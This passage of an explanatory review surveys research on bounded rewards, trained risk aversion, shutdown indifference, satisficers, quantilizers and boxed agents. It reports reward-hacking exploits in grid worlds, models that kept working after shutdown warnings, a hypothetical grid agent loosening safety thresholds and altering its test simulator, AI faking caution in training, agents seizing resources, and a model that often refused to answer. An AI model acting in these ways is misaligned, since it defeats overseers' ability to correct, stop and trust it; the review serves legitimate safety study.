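In a simplified version of the grid, the best possible policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so the recovery came after pressing had stopped being worthwhile. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and that only about 3 in 20 would succeed. The remedy works here because the designer knew which action was the cheat and could penalize it. Gao and colleagues discovered the emoji exploit in their process reward only after a model had learned it in training.

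The needs reward helped when the agent could not reset it. With the task reward alone, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey. Adding the needs reward raised this to 20 of 20, mostly because it rewarded the agent for picking up the key and opening the door. When the agent also had the reset action, 1 of 20 runs solved it.

Metoyer also looked for a different exploit, in which the agent repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again to relieve the same need. The ceiling makes this pointless, yet agents in DoorKey did it when their needs grew quickly, in 18 of 20 runs at one setting. Their returns were negative because the other two needs went unmet. The behavior disappeared in runs that did not normalize advantages, and it never lasted in KeyCorridor. When agents instead received a fixed bonus for each pick-up, with no limit on the total, they exploited it in all 20 runs even without normalization,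 with nearly 300 pick-ups per episode. The bounded reward made this exploit less common but did not prevent it.

The study covers only two small grid worlds and one algorithm, with essentially one group of settings. Metoyer did not vary the bonus that PPO gives a policy for staying random, which may matter a great deal when the policies are almost random. Metoyer also calculated that solving yields more reward only after the training runs were done. Metoyer did write down predictions before most rounds of experiments and reported all of them, including the 9 of 23 hypotheses that failed, but the only record of when the predictions were fixed is Metoyer's own.

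The experiment measured task success and behavior. It shows that a bounded reward does not stop a learner from being drawn to an easy source of satisfaction, even when the best policy would use that source briefly and move on. It doesn't show that the agents acquired a goal, since agents that act almost at random are hardly pursuing one. Arguments for bounded objectives usually concern what the best policy would do, and training did not reach that policy here or in Bates and colleagues' network-defense experiments.

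### Tests that nobody seems to have run

A set-point reward, which penalizes excess, would be a stronger test than a cap. Metoyer's needs are not quite set points, because each is best at zero and the agent cannot overshoot. Pihlakas and Pyykkö have proposed grid-world benchmarks with homeostatic and bounded objectives, which could test whether an agent stops when it has enough. Comparable set-point tests of language models are hard to find and may not exist.

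There also seems to be no published study that trains otherwise identical agents on rewards of different shapes and then changes their circumstances to see what they aim at. The work on reward models comes closest on the training side, since Fu and colleagues varied only the reward's ceiling in some of their runs. But a better score doesn't show what a model aims at. The model they trained on a saturating reward could have given the same answers on AlpacaEval whether it wanted approval up to a point, without limit or not at all.

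## Training diminishing returns or indifference directly

Designers who want an agent with limited aims can choose a specific preference and reward the agent for acting on it, instead of relying on the shape of the reward. Researchers have tried this with reluctance to risk a sure gain for a chance at a much larger one, and with indifference to how long a task lasts. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who helped propose both, also coauthored most of the experiments, so there is little independent evidence.

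### The case for risk-averse AI

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, June 2026), by Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that AI companies should train systems for which resources such as money and computing power have diminishing value. Such a system would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. The proposal concerns only how the system values resources as a means to its goals, which could be anything, such as following instructions, gaining knowledge or making paperclips.

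Thornley and MacAskill want this attitude as a safeguard in case training gives a system goals its developers didn't intend. If the system values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has an even chance of seizing everything, only an offer of more than half the universe would persuade it to cooperate. A risk-averse system would accept far less, an amount developers could credibly promise to give it.

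The attitude they recommend is *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA. An agent with wealth $w$ in dollars has the utility

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra money loses its value. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the sure $40 has a utility of 0.330 and the gamble 0.316, and the agent would trade the gamble for any sure sum above about $38. Unlike a square root, this function has a ceiling. However much wealth a rebellion might bring, an even chance of success is worth at most 0.5. A 51% chance that the developers keep their word beats it once they offer about $394, equivalent to a wage of some ten cents a day. The bargain works only if the agent thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion.

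An agent can be too risk-averse. If $\alpha$ were a hundred times larger, the agent would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. So $\alpha$ should be neither too low nor too high, though Thornley and MacAskill think the range of safe values is wide.

Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) has a practical advantage for training, because an agent with it makes the same choices between gambles whether it has $1 or $1 million. The trainer can therefore mark a choice right or wrong without knowing how much money the agent thinks it has. With other kinds of risk aversion, the right answer depends on the agent's wealth.

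### Concave rewards and risk-averse choices

The workshop's designer could use the concave reward, the square root of the number of parts, which discourages gambling with parts. Or the designer could show the agent pairs of gambles and give 1 point when it picks the option an agent with diminishing returns would pick, and 0 otherwise. This second reward is pass/fail, and the diminishing returns are in the standard the grader applies.

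A concave reward and direct training on choices can teach the same behavior when a task contains gambles. But a concave reward teaches nothing about risk if the agent never has a risky option, and what it does teach is about parts, not money the agent controls. Nearly all the evidence on trained risk aversion comes from training on choices, so it shows how well a taught preference generalizes but provides little evidence on whether a concave reward produces an agent whose wants have diminishing returns.

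The term also has another meaning in language-model training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that make rare harmful outputs less common by concentrating on a model's lowest-scoring answers. These methods build caution about bad answers into the training objective, whatever the model's own attitude to resources.

Thornley and MacAskill suggest several ways to teach the preference. Developers could write it into the document that describes how a model should behave, and train on that document. They could finetune the model on invented texts that describe AI systems as risk-averse, or on answers to hypothetical gambles. They could also use activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. In a more ambitious method, Resource Lottery Training, the trainer offers the system a choice with real stakes,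 such as $4 for sure or an even chance of $10. The trainer reinforces the risk-averse choice, runs the lottery and lets the system spend its winnings, subject to safety checks.

Their other ambitious method, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, links the reward to the preference by calculation. It leaves the reward unchanged and pays the agent money, sized so that

$$u(A_T) = \beta G + u(A_0)$$

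where $G$ is the return, $A_0$ and $A_T$ are the agent's wealth before and after the rollout, and $\beta$ is a scale the designer chooses. Any policy that raises the average return then raises the average utility of money too.

Suppose the workshop agent starts with nothing, earns a point per part, and each point must add 0.05 to its utility. With $\alpha = 0.01$, five parts pay $28.77 and nine pay $59.78. The agent can choose between a sure five parts and an even chance of nine or none. On average, the sure option earns more points (5 against 4.5), but the gamble earns more money ($29.89 against $28.77). An agent that wanted to maximize its average payment would gamble and earn fewer points on average, so training would weaken that tendency. Twenty parts would require an infinite payment, so the method needs a cap on the reward.

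This method does not work with plain pass/fail training, where a rollout earns either 0 or 1, because every agent that likes money wants the higher payment as often as possible, whatever its attitude to risk. Thornley and MacAskill reply that many pass/fail set-ups also penalize long answers, so more than two returns are possible, and that a trainer could let the agent bet on its own success.

More fundamentally, the method cannot make an agent care about the money, because an agent that just wants to make parts earns the same reward as one with the intended attitude to wealth.

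Thornley and MacAskill hope to shape what the system ultimately wants. They prefer training with real resources to training with points because a system that was cautious about points might still be reckless in pursuit of paperclips. They conjecture that a rational, well-informed system that learned caution about resources would have to hold goals that justify that caution, since resources can buy almost anything. But a language model could instead learn to answer questions about gambles cautiously out of a habit that has little connection to its other goals.

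They also list their own doubts. Training in one area can change behavior in others, so training a model to be cautious might also make it timid or regretful, like some of the cautious characters in its training text. Outsiders might try to hire a system that works for small sums, although it would probably trust its developers' offers more. A cautious system might also refuse instructions it believed would slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe. They calculate that a system at least 50% sure of receiving and spending its pay even in a catastrophe would tolerate a doubling of the risk, and one at least 90% sure would tolerate a tenfold rise. Some instructions could raise a tiny risk a thousandfold, so they advise against combining this kind of caution with the goal of maximizing welfare.

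An ambitious system might also fake caution during training. Proponents of training risk aversion hope that a system will learn it quickly, before it is capable of faking it. They cite an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o choose cautiously after one pass through 32 examples. That speed is encouraging, but a system could also learn a superficial habit quickly. It is also unclear whether caution about small sums extends to enormous ones, because no developer can safely train a system on real opportunities to seize power. Experiments can address this doubt more readily than the others.

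### From small gambles to astronomical ones

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this by training the small language model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100. In the hardest test, a safe option labeled "Cooperate" offered a better chance of a modest sum, and a risky option offered a smaller chance of resources far beyond today's world economy. The stakes in training and testing differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude.

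Supervised finetuning used 1,000 worked answers that calculated the CARA choice. Tie training replaced 300 of those examples with questions where two or three options were exactly equal in value. Preference optimization used 600 pairs of answers, with the CARA answer in each pair marked as better than the answer with the highest average payoff. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* has two published abstracts with somewhat different results, one attached to the paper and one in the workshop listing.

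| Training | "Cooperate" rate, workshop listing | "Cooperate" rate, paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.45% | 2% |
| Supervised finetuning | 65% | about 70% |
| Tie training | 67% | about 70% |
| Preference optimization | 46% | 52% |
| Activation steering | Poor on Qwen | 39% |

In both versions, training on choices about small sums greatly changed choices about enormous ones. The researchers found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen and in models from Google and Meta. They also trained a reward model to judge written reasoning about gambles. It scored properly risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons in the paper and 100% in the workshop listing. Choosing the better of two pieces of reasoning is easier than producing good reasoning, but the result suggests that graders could reliably recognize risk aversion.

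The trained models still failed to cooperate about a third of the time, which Zhang and colleagues say is too often for a reliable failsafe. If a system had a 70% chance of passing up each opportunity to rebel, independently of the others, it would pass up ten in a row only about 3% of the time.

The size of the jump in stakes may also exaggerate how much the models learned. In one benchmark question, the model has $70,000 in the bank. Option A has an 86% chance of a $28,000 gain, and option B has a 78% chance of an $890,000 gain. Either option loses the whole balance if it fails. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a loss of $70,000 outweighs any gain, so the correct answer is the option less likely to fail, although B is worth about $665,000 more on average. A model could answer such questions by picking the option more likely to succeed, a rule that works equally well for $100 and for a galaxy. Only questions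 that penalize excessive caution can show whether a model is using that rule.

The learned caution also spread partly to gambles over computing time, lives saved and money for a user, without significantly lowering scores on a general knowledge test. This is evidence that the model didn't just learn a narrow habit about its own dollars. The spread isn't clearly desirable, however, because the proposal is to make systems cautious about their own resources while letting developers choose a different attitude when lives or a customer's money are at stake.

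### Training a cautious character

If a model learns a rule for answering menus of gambles, changing the format should reveal it. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to avoid teaching such a rule by never training on these menus. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, which they called constitutions. One line reads, "I am risk-averse, not timid". Each constitution also stated the CARA formula with $\alpha = 0.01$.

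They then used two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student answered 960 open-ended prompts about decisions under uncertainty, in areas from personal finance to charity. The teacher had the constitution in its prompt, and training moved the probability the student gave each word of its answers toward the probability the teacher gave that word. The student thus learned to behave as if the constitution were in its own prompt. The researchers compared students trained on twelve constitutions with models trained by the three methods of Zhang and colleagues that use example answers.

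The experiments used two sizes of Qwen and two of Gemma. Some tests made the choice part of a larger task, required the model to act through a software tool, replaced the probabilities with words such as "likely", or let the model divide a budget freely. On these tests, the best student averaged 0.90 and 0.95 for the two Qwen models, compared with 0.46 to 0.57 for the models trained on gambles. Without a menu of options, the models trained on gambles often reproduced the layout of their training answers and put the whole budget on the gamble. This is good evidence that some of the caution in the original benchmark was tied to its format.

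The advantage did not appear in the Gemma models, where training on gambles did as well or better. Gemma students nevertheless took on the character more fully than Qwen students, whose cooperation rates stopped rising early. The larger Gemma model became too cautious, and on questions close to the point of indifference it turned down every gamble it should have taken. The Qwen figures are also for the best of twelve students, so they overstate how well the method typically works.

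Statements about identity in the constitution worked better than instructions for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually lowered the cooperation rate. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the text. In all four models, training also increased the preference for smaller rewards sooner over larger ones later. The CARA formula does not require impatience, so the models seem to have learned a broader disposition than the one the researchers specified.

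### The attitudes models already have

Developers who adopted the proposal might be working against a trend toward risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured models' attitudes to risk with a method from behavioral economics. They had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, then estimated the sure amount each model valued equally to the gamble. This was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, indicating risk aversion, but 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The researchers count 9.49 as perfect neutrality because the sure amounts came in whole tokens.

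The researchers attribute this to newer models being more likely to calculate the average payoff and choose the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol treated many decisions as pure arithmetic and gave surprisingly little weight to what the payoff was or to legal limits. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and responded more to context, and Opus 5.5 was more extreme and often refused to answer. The researchers conclude that greater capability doesn't inevitably make models risk-neutral, so developers have room to influence the outcome.

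Opus 5's measured attitude to risk also shifted by up to about 1.5 tokens when the researchers changed how they presented the choices, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 barely moved. The paper calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures measure variation, so larger numbers mean less stability. A model's apparent caution may therefore depend partly on how researchers ask. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that the method cannot distinguish dislike of risk from having no use for more of the good, and that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

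### Indifference to the length of a run

An agent that expects to achieve more by running longer has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Training it to have no preference between short and long runs would remove that reason, even if it still cared how well it did within a run of a given length. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents toward this kind of indifference with a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

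DReST lowers the reward for repeatedly choosing rounds of the same length. Suppose the reward for a round is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, multiplied by 0.9 for each time it has already chosen that length. After three short rounds, collecting every coin earns a reward of 0.73 in another short round and 1 in a long one. An agent that cannot remember its earlier rounds does best by choosing each length about half the time. Equal rewards for both lengths would leave an existing preference for long rounds in place, but DReST gradually removes it by lowering the reward for whichever length the agent favors.

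Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the experiments. Agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could delay the end of the game by stepping on a button. The researchers scored them on two measures. *Usefulness* is the number of coins collected as a share of the most that any policy could collect in a run of the same length, averaged over the lengths the agent chose. *Neutrality* measures how evenly the agent divides its choices:

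$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l}\Pr(l)\,\log_2 \Pr(l)$$

where $\Pr(l)$ is the probability of a run of length $l$. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a split of 90% to 10%, and zero for an agent that always chooses the same length. Agents trained with DReST came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that this success hides a large loss. When a longer run gives access to more coins, an ordinary agent usually presses the button and collects them. An agent trained with DReST presses it only about half the time, no matter how many coins the extra time would bring. Its usefulness score doesn't fall, because the measure compares short runs only with other short runs. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

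Thorstad also questions whether the loss is necessary. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept working after a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad argues that if clear requests mostly work, indifference gives up too much. His argument is strongest for an agent that has to decide for itself when a job is finished, because when people set the length of the run, the agent loses little by having no preference about that length.

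But like the CoinRun agent, these agents may depend on cues that never varied in training, so the grid experiments don't show whether they would stay indifferent in a new setting.

### Whether trained caution would last

The most immediate objection to the evidence on risk aversion is that a model's stated choices may not match its conduct. Every test of enormous stakes described here used imaginary money, and a capable model can identify these offers as hypothetical. The tests by Dhoot and colleagues in which the model acted through a tool come closer to measuring conduct, though the resources were still imaginary. Paying real money in training would help with small sums, but it can't make the largest stakes real.

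An agent might also abandon its caution when it considers several choices together. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number of parts it has would take a sure 11 over an even chance of 40 or none. But if it faces that choice twice and considers both together, gambling twice gives an average utility of 5.40, against 4.69 for a sure 22, so it gambles both times. A system that knows it will face many such choices, or that many copies of it will, could do the same. A CARA agent doesn't, because if it turns down each independent gamble on its own, it turns down any collection of them. Thornley and MacAskill add that CARA preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, so nobody can exploit an agent with those preferences through a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

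This removes one motive for changing the preference but doesn't give the agent a reason to keep it. Thornley and MacAskill admit that choosing a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise to them. A reflective system might agree, particularly if it also has other goals that greater wealth would serve. The guarantee also applies only to an exact CARA agent, and the trained models are rough approximations that already often choose the risky option.

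The remaining objection is that useful work sometimes requires risk. An AI that runs a large company or works on a difficult research problem has to make bets that can fail. Thornley and MacAskill reply that an agent can be cautious with its own wealth and still take risks on an employer's behalf. Most hedge-fund traders dislike risking their own money, but their pay encourages them to take risks with the fund's. Developers could design payments for AI systems in the same way.

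Critics answer that a system motivated by payment does only as well as the people paying can measure, and safety research is hard to measure. Deferring payment partly solves this. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, the $394 offer becomes about $633 if the developers need five years to judge the work. But the system must still expect its employers to recognize good work eventually. The hedge-fund comparison also assumes that caution about one's own money can be kept separate from caution about other people's, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, caution about one's own money partly spread to money for a user.

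## Whether an agent with a bounded aim would act within bounds

Suppose training went as the designer hoped, and the workshop agent wants exactly ten parts in the bin. Many people who study AI risk would still not expect it to stop working after the tenth part, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded.

### The pull toward certainty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known form of this objection in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. After making the millionth, the AI still assigns a tiny probability to having miscounted, and it has no other goal. It may therefore keep counting and acquire more computers and materials to make the count more certain.

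The workshop agent can recount the parts, make spares, guard the bin, and stop people from switching it off before it has finished checking. Metal, money and control of the building help with all of this, so an agent that wants only ten parts can have a use for a lot of each.

Extreme steps can also go wrong. If the agent tries to seize the building and fails, the owners will switch it off with the order unfilled. Let $p$ be the agent's chance of success if it behaves normally, $p'$ its chance if an extreme plan works, and $r$ the risk that the plan fails and ruins everything. The agent gains from the plan only if

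$$(1-r)\,p' > p, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad r < 1-\frac{p}{p'}$$

If the plan would raise the agent's chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999, the agent accepts it only if the risk of ruin is below about 0.9%. Now suppose an agent has an uncapped aim, and control of the building would let it make parts worth a million times as much as the current order. That agent accepts the plan even if the plan's chance of success is only about one in a million.

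The next table gives the largest risk of ruin that the bounded agent accepts for a plan that would raise its chance of success to 0.999.

| Chance of success without the plan | Largest acceptable risk of ruin |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 9.9% |
| 99% | 0.9% |
| 99.8% | 0.1% |

An agent with a bounded aim has no reason to accept a risk larger than its present chance of failure. The bounded aim therefore discourages reckless gambles as long as the agent expects to succeed without them. An agent with poor prospects has much less to lose, so setting a very hard target removes most of this protection.

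Even an agent with a 99% chance of success would seize the building if doing so cut its risk of failure to one in a thousand. More capable agents run smaller risks in such attempts, so a bounded aim that keeps a weak agent from seizing the building may not stop a strong one.

### What a small cost does

So far the agent has cared only about the ten parts. Suppose it also cares slightly about time. It thinks there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted, and each recount catches nine-tenths of the remaining errors. The first recount raises its chance of success by 0.009, the second by 0.0009, and so on. If the agent weighs the time a recount takes at 0.0005 of the value of the order, it recounts twice and stops. If it gives that time 500 times less weight, it recounts four times. Each recount takes as long as the one before but adds only a tenth as much to the chance of success, so even a very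 slight concern for time soon ends the checking.

The same reasoning applies to seizing the building, which can add at most 0.009 to the value the agent expects. If the agent values leaving other people's property alone at 1% of the order's value, or 0.01, it rejects the plan even if the plan can't fail. An agent that stands to gain a million times the order's value would ignore so small a concern. A bound on the main aim thus lets weak secondary concerns determine what the agent does, which is a stronger argument for bounded aims than the idea that the agent will be content.

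It works only if the agent has those concerns and they cover the act in question. An agent that dislikes using up the workshop's metal has no reason to avoid taking metal from next door. A capable agent may also find ways to check and guard that use too few resources to deter it.

### Agents that accept anything good enough

A *satisficer* accepts any option that is good enough. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described one in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). It values paperclips in proportion to their number and has a target of nine, so it is satisfied once it is 90% sure of having made ten. It has no reason to seek more certainty, whereas an agent that maximizes a bounded utility may obsessively count the paperclips it has.

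The trouble is that a satisficer has no objection to doing more. Armstrong puts the point in symbols in *Agents that don’t become maximisers*. A maximizer prefers plan A to plan B if A has the higher expected utility, $E(U\mid A) > E(U\mid B)$. A satisficer judges a plan by $g(E(U))$, where $g$ is 0 below the target and 1 from the target upward. Since $g$ never falls as expected utility rises,

$$g(E(U\mid A)) \ge g(E(U\mid B))$$

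and the satisficer may choose whatever the maximizer would. An agent that can rewrite itself or build other agents may even find that creating a maximizer is the simplest way to reach its target.

The argument shows only that a satisficer may become a maximizer, not that it wants to, as the title claims. What a satisficer does depends on the order in which it considers its options. If it stops at the first one that is good enough, it will probably make ten parts when it starts with familiar methods, but it will carry out the most powerful plan it can think of when it starts with that. A satisficer that judges options by their average outcome will also accept wild gambles. With a target of ten parts, it finds one chance in a thousand of ten thousand parts as acceptable as a certain ten.

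### Aiming for an average, neither more nor less

Armstrong's alternative is an agent that wants its expected utility to fall within a range, so that too much is as bad as too little. He gives an example to show that such an agent need not maximize any utility. Three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected value between 4 and 6. One action is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. If it decides in advance which action to take from each pair, only two of its eight possible plans fall within the range, both averaging 5. Both are also circular, such as the plan that takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. An agent that maximizes expected utility never has circular preferences.

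A commenter objected that this agent might still gather resources to become 99.999% rather than 99.9% likely to stay in the range. Armstrong replied that the target is an expected value, so a plan with a 90% chance of success meets a target of 0.8 to 1. He added that if the agent doubted its own calculations, the 90% would only fall to something like 89%, which still meets the target. This answers the objection well, but he conceded that the agent could also follow an extreme plan and add enough deliberate inefficiency to bring the expected value back down.

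The agent may also have a reason to stay ignorant. In Armstrong's example, an agent that wants its belief in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6 does better not to watch a videotape that would settle the matter. A workshop agent that wanted its expected number of parts to stay near ten could have a similar reason not to look in the bin.

SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximize, has worked out how an agent acting over many steps can make the expected total of some quantity equal a target, which the project calls an aspiration. If the agent's model of the world is right, it can do this whenever the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy can achieve. This is because the agent can choose at random between the policy that minimizes the expected total and the one that maximizes it, with the odds set to match the target.

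An agent that only has to meet a target on average could do so disastrously, by randomizing between extremes. In SatisfIA's example, an agent that must return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level randomizes between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA instead proposes an algorithm that works one step at a time. The agent picks one action whose target is at or below what it needs and one whose target is at or above it, chooses between them at random with probabilities that give the needed value on average, and passes an adjusted target to the next step.

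In another of the project's examples, an agent shops for apples at a market that sells them in packs of three, and it can buy one pack or two. If it wants four apples on average, it can walk there and buy one pack two-thirds of the time and two packs otherwise, though it will never come home with exactly four. It could also take public transport, which reaches the market in time on only two trips in three. If it wanted three apples on average, it would buy one or two packs with equal chance when it arrived in time. It would accept from the outset that a third of its trips would bring nothing, which an agent that maximized certainty would never do.

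Many policies can hit the target average, and SatisfIA aims to choose among them by favoring those with less variation or fewer side effects. The safety of the design therefore depends largely on these extra criteria. The project also assumes that people write the decision procedure by hand and that it does not emerge from training, which excludes an agent that is a single large neural network. A designer who can adjust only the reward function therefore cannot build a SatisfIA agent.

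### Choosing at random among the better plans

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which limits how hard an agent searches. It starts from a base probability distribution over plans, such as those a careful person might come up with. It ranks these plans by expected score, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its original probability. No plan can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful plan and the agent keeps the best 1%, its chance of picking a harmful plan is at most one in ten thousand.

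The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. It also weakens quickly over a series of decisions, because the possible increase in risk multiplies with each one. An agent that chooses from the best tenth of its options ten times in a row can make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. In practice, SatisfIA points out, the number of possible policies also grows so fast with the size of the environment that no agent can scan a considerable share of them.

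Pass/fail training can come close to producing a quantilizer, because an agent that exactly copies its passing attempts keeps the relative odds among them. The quantilizer's $q$ is the original pass rate, so if 35% of attempts pass, each passing plan becomes about 2.9 times as likely. This inference holds only for a single task and an idealized agent, and it is much less reassuring for hard tasks. If one attempt in ten thousand passes, and one in a million passes by a harmful route, copying successes raises the share of harmful attempts to 1%.

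### A theorem about scoring outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that very capable agents need some limit of this kind. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. In their model, the designer's true preferences give every outcome a value between −1 and 1, but the agent has only a proxy for them. It knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest average proxy score.

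They compare the result with two baselines. An agent that acts without any knowledge of its environment achieves little and does little damage, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. An agent that competently pursues an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, with results close to worthless for the designer. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. They prove that a proxy can avoid catastrophe only if

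$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\Vert\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

Here $I$ is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the designer's preferences. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true value when a capable agent pursues the best goal a designer could pick without any such information. The function $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these averages.

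If the threshold is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, the second factor is about 4 bits. If the chance of attaining any particular outcome is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of safe outcomes to cover what might turn out to be attainable. Many language models are larger than half a gigabyte, so how much the theorem limits designers in practice depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured. The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others. An extended version allows for groups of outcomes that share a value, but still treats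 the groups as unrelated.

The theorem covers bounded rewards. The true values are bounded, the simplest case in the paper scores outcomes as 1 or 0, and the proxy may give many outcomes the same score, so a capped or pass/fail proxy qualifies. One of the paper's examples shows why a ceiling on the score need not prevent dangerous behavior. An agent runs the software of an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. The best possible score is zero outages with every test passed. The agent reaches that score by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and by altering the simulator, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

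For the flat part of a bounded reward, however, the result depends on an assumption about ties. When several policies earn the same top score, the agent in the model picks among their outcomes by an arbitrary fixed order unrelated to the designer's wishes. If a proxy gives every outcome the same score, for example, it carries no information, so the theorem implies catastrophe, even though the agent has nothing to gain from doing anything unusual. An agent that settled ties by doing what it would have done anyway would be harmless, and a language model trained with a penalty for drifting from a reference model is closer to this second agent. But exact ties will be rare if the agent cares about certainty. An agent that maximizes without restraint will choose a plan with a 0.999 chance of a pass over one with a 0.99 chance, whatever the more certain plan involves.

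Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, in which the agent pays a price for departing from the policies that are best without any knowledge of the environment. It then chooses policy $\pi$ with probability

$$P(\pi) \;\propto\; P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}$$

where $P_0$ is the starting distribution, $\hat f$ is the average proxy score and $\lambda$ is the strength of optimization. However little information the proxy may carry, there is some proxy and some value of $\lambda$ that beat the starting point, provided that some of the starting policies are better than others. The proof doesn't show how to find the right strength in practice.

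If scores lie between 0 and 1, no policy can become more than $e^\lambda$ times as likely as it was at the start. When $\lambda$ is 4.6, that factor is about 100, which is the same guarantee a quantilizer gives when it keeps the best 1%. If scores are unbounded, there is no such limit, because a high enough score can outweigh any starting probability, however low.

### Coherent agents that are not hungry for resources

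The certainty argument often has a more general, flawed argument behind it. This argument is that a useful agent must not let others exploit it through a series of bad trades, so it must act as if it maximized some utility function, and will therefore want resources. The last step doesn't follow, because a utility function can score the agent's own actions or the whole history of what happened, as well as the final state of the world. A workshop agent could value following the order sheet and staying at its bench, and count any run in which it left the bench as a failure. Its preferences would be consistent, and seizing the building would count as a failure because the agent would have to leave its bench.

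Chess programs show that an agent can be very skilled within a narrow scope. They play far better than any person, but they choose only among legal moves and never try to disable the opponent's computer. Similarly, a trading agent could act as a pure profit-maximizer would whenever that is legal, and otherwise make no trade. The theorem on consequentialist objectives does not apply to objectives that score actions directly.

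Such preferences are harder to train. A trader's profits arrive every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. A grader that can't tell proper conduct from conduct that looks proper will reward both. Scoring actions also gives up some of what people want from advanced AI. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but can't approve the individual steps without that knowledge. These are reasons to expect pressure toward scoring outcomes, but they don't show that a coherent agent must want control.

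### A limit on time and reach

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an agent that is still a maximizer, but only of its reward for the current episode. The design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), formalizes the sealed room that Cohen described in his podcast interview. The operator types in rewards between 0 and 1, and opening the door ends the episode, with any remaining steps earning 0. Power in the outside world is therefore useless to BoMAI.

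BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn a lot from watching. These episodes become rarer over time, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The hard part is making sure the agent understands its situation correctly. As in the magic box example, its experience fits two explanations, because its reward could be the number the operator typed or the number stored in the computer's memory. If it believed the second, it could try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would alter the memory. The design favors the first, harmless explanation by penalizing any model of the world that needs a lot of working memory during an episode, on the assumption that modeling the room alone takes less memory than modeling the room and the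 world outside.

If that assumption holds and the penalty is severe enough, BoMAI will very probably stop having ambitions outside the room at some point. The proof doesn't establish when this will happen, and it guarantees nothing about earlier episodes. The evidence for the assumption is indirect, mainly that successful game-playing agents use more memory in larger environments. No computer could run the algorithm, since it has to consider a vast number of possible worlds. The operator also gets convincing answers, which may not be correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this last problem tolerable because people can keep adjusting a system that deceives them harmlessly.

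The ceiling on each reward contributes little to BoMAI's safety. The same paper argues that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that took over the world could secure maximal reward "for the rest of its lifetime". BoMAI lacks this motive because it seeks reward only within the current episode, and the walls keep it from using the outside world to influence that episode.

### Whether a high score is cheap to provide

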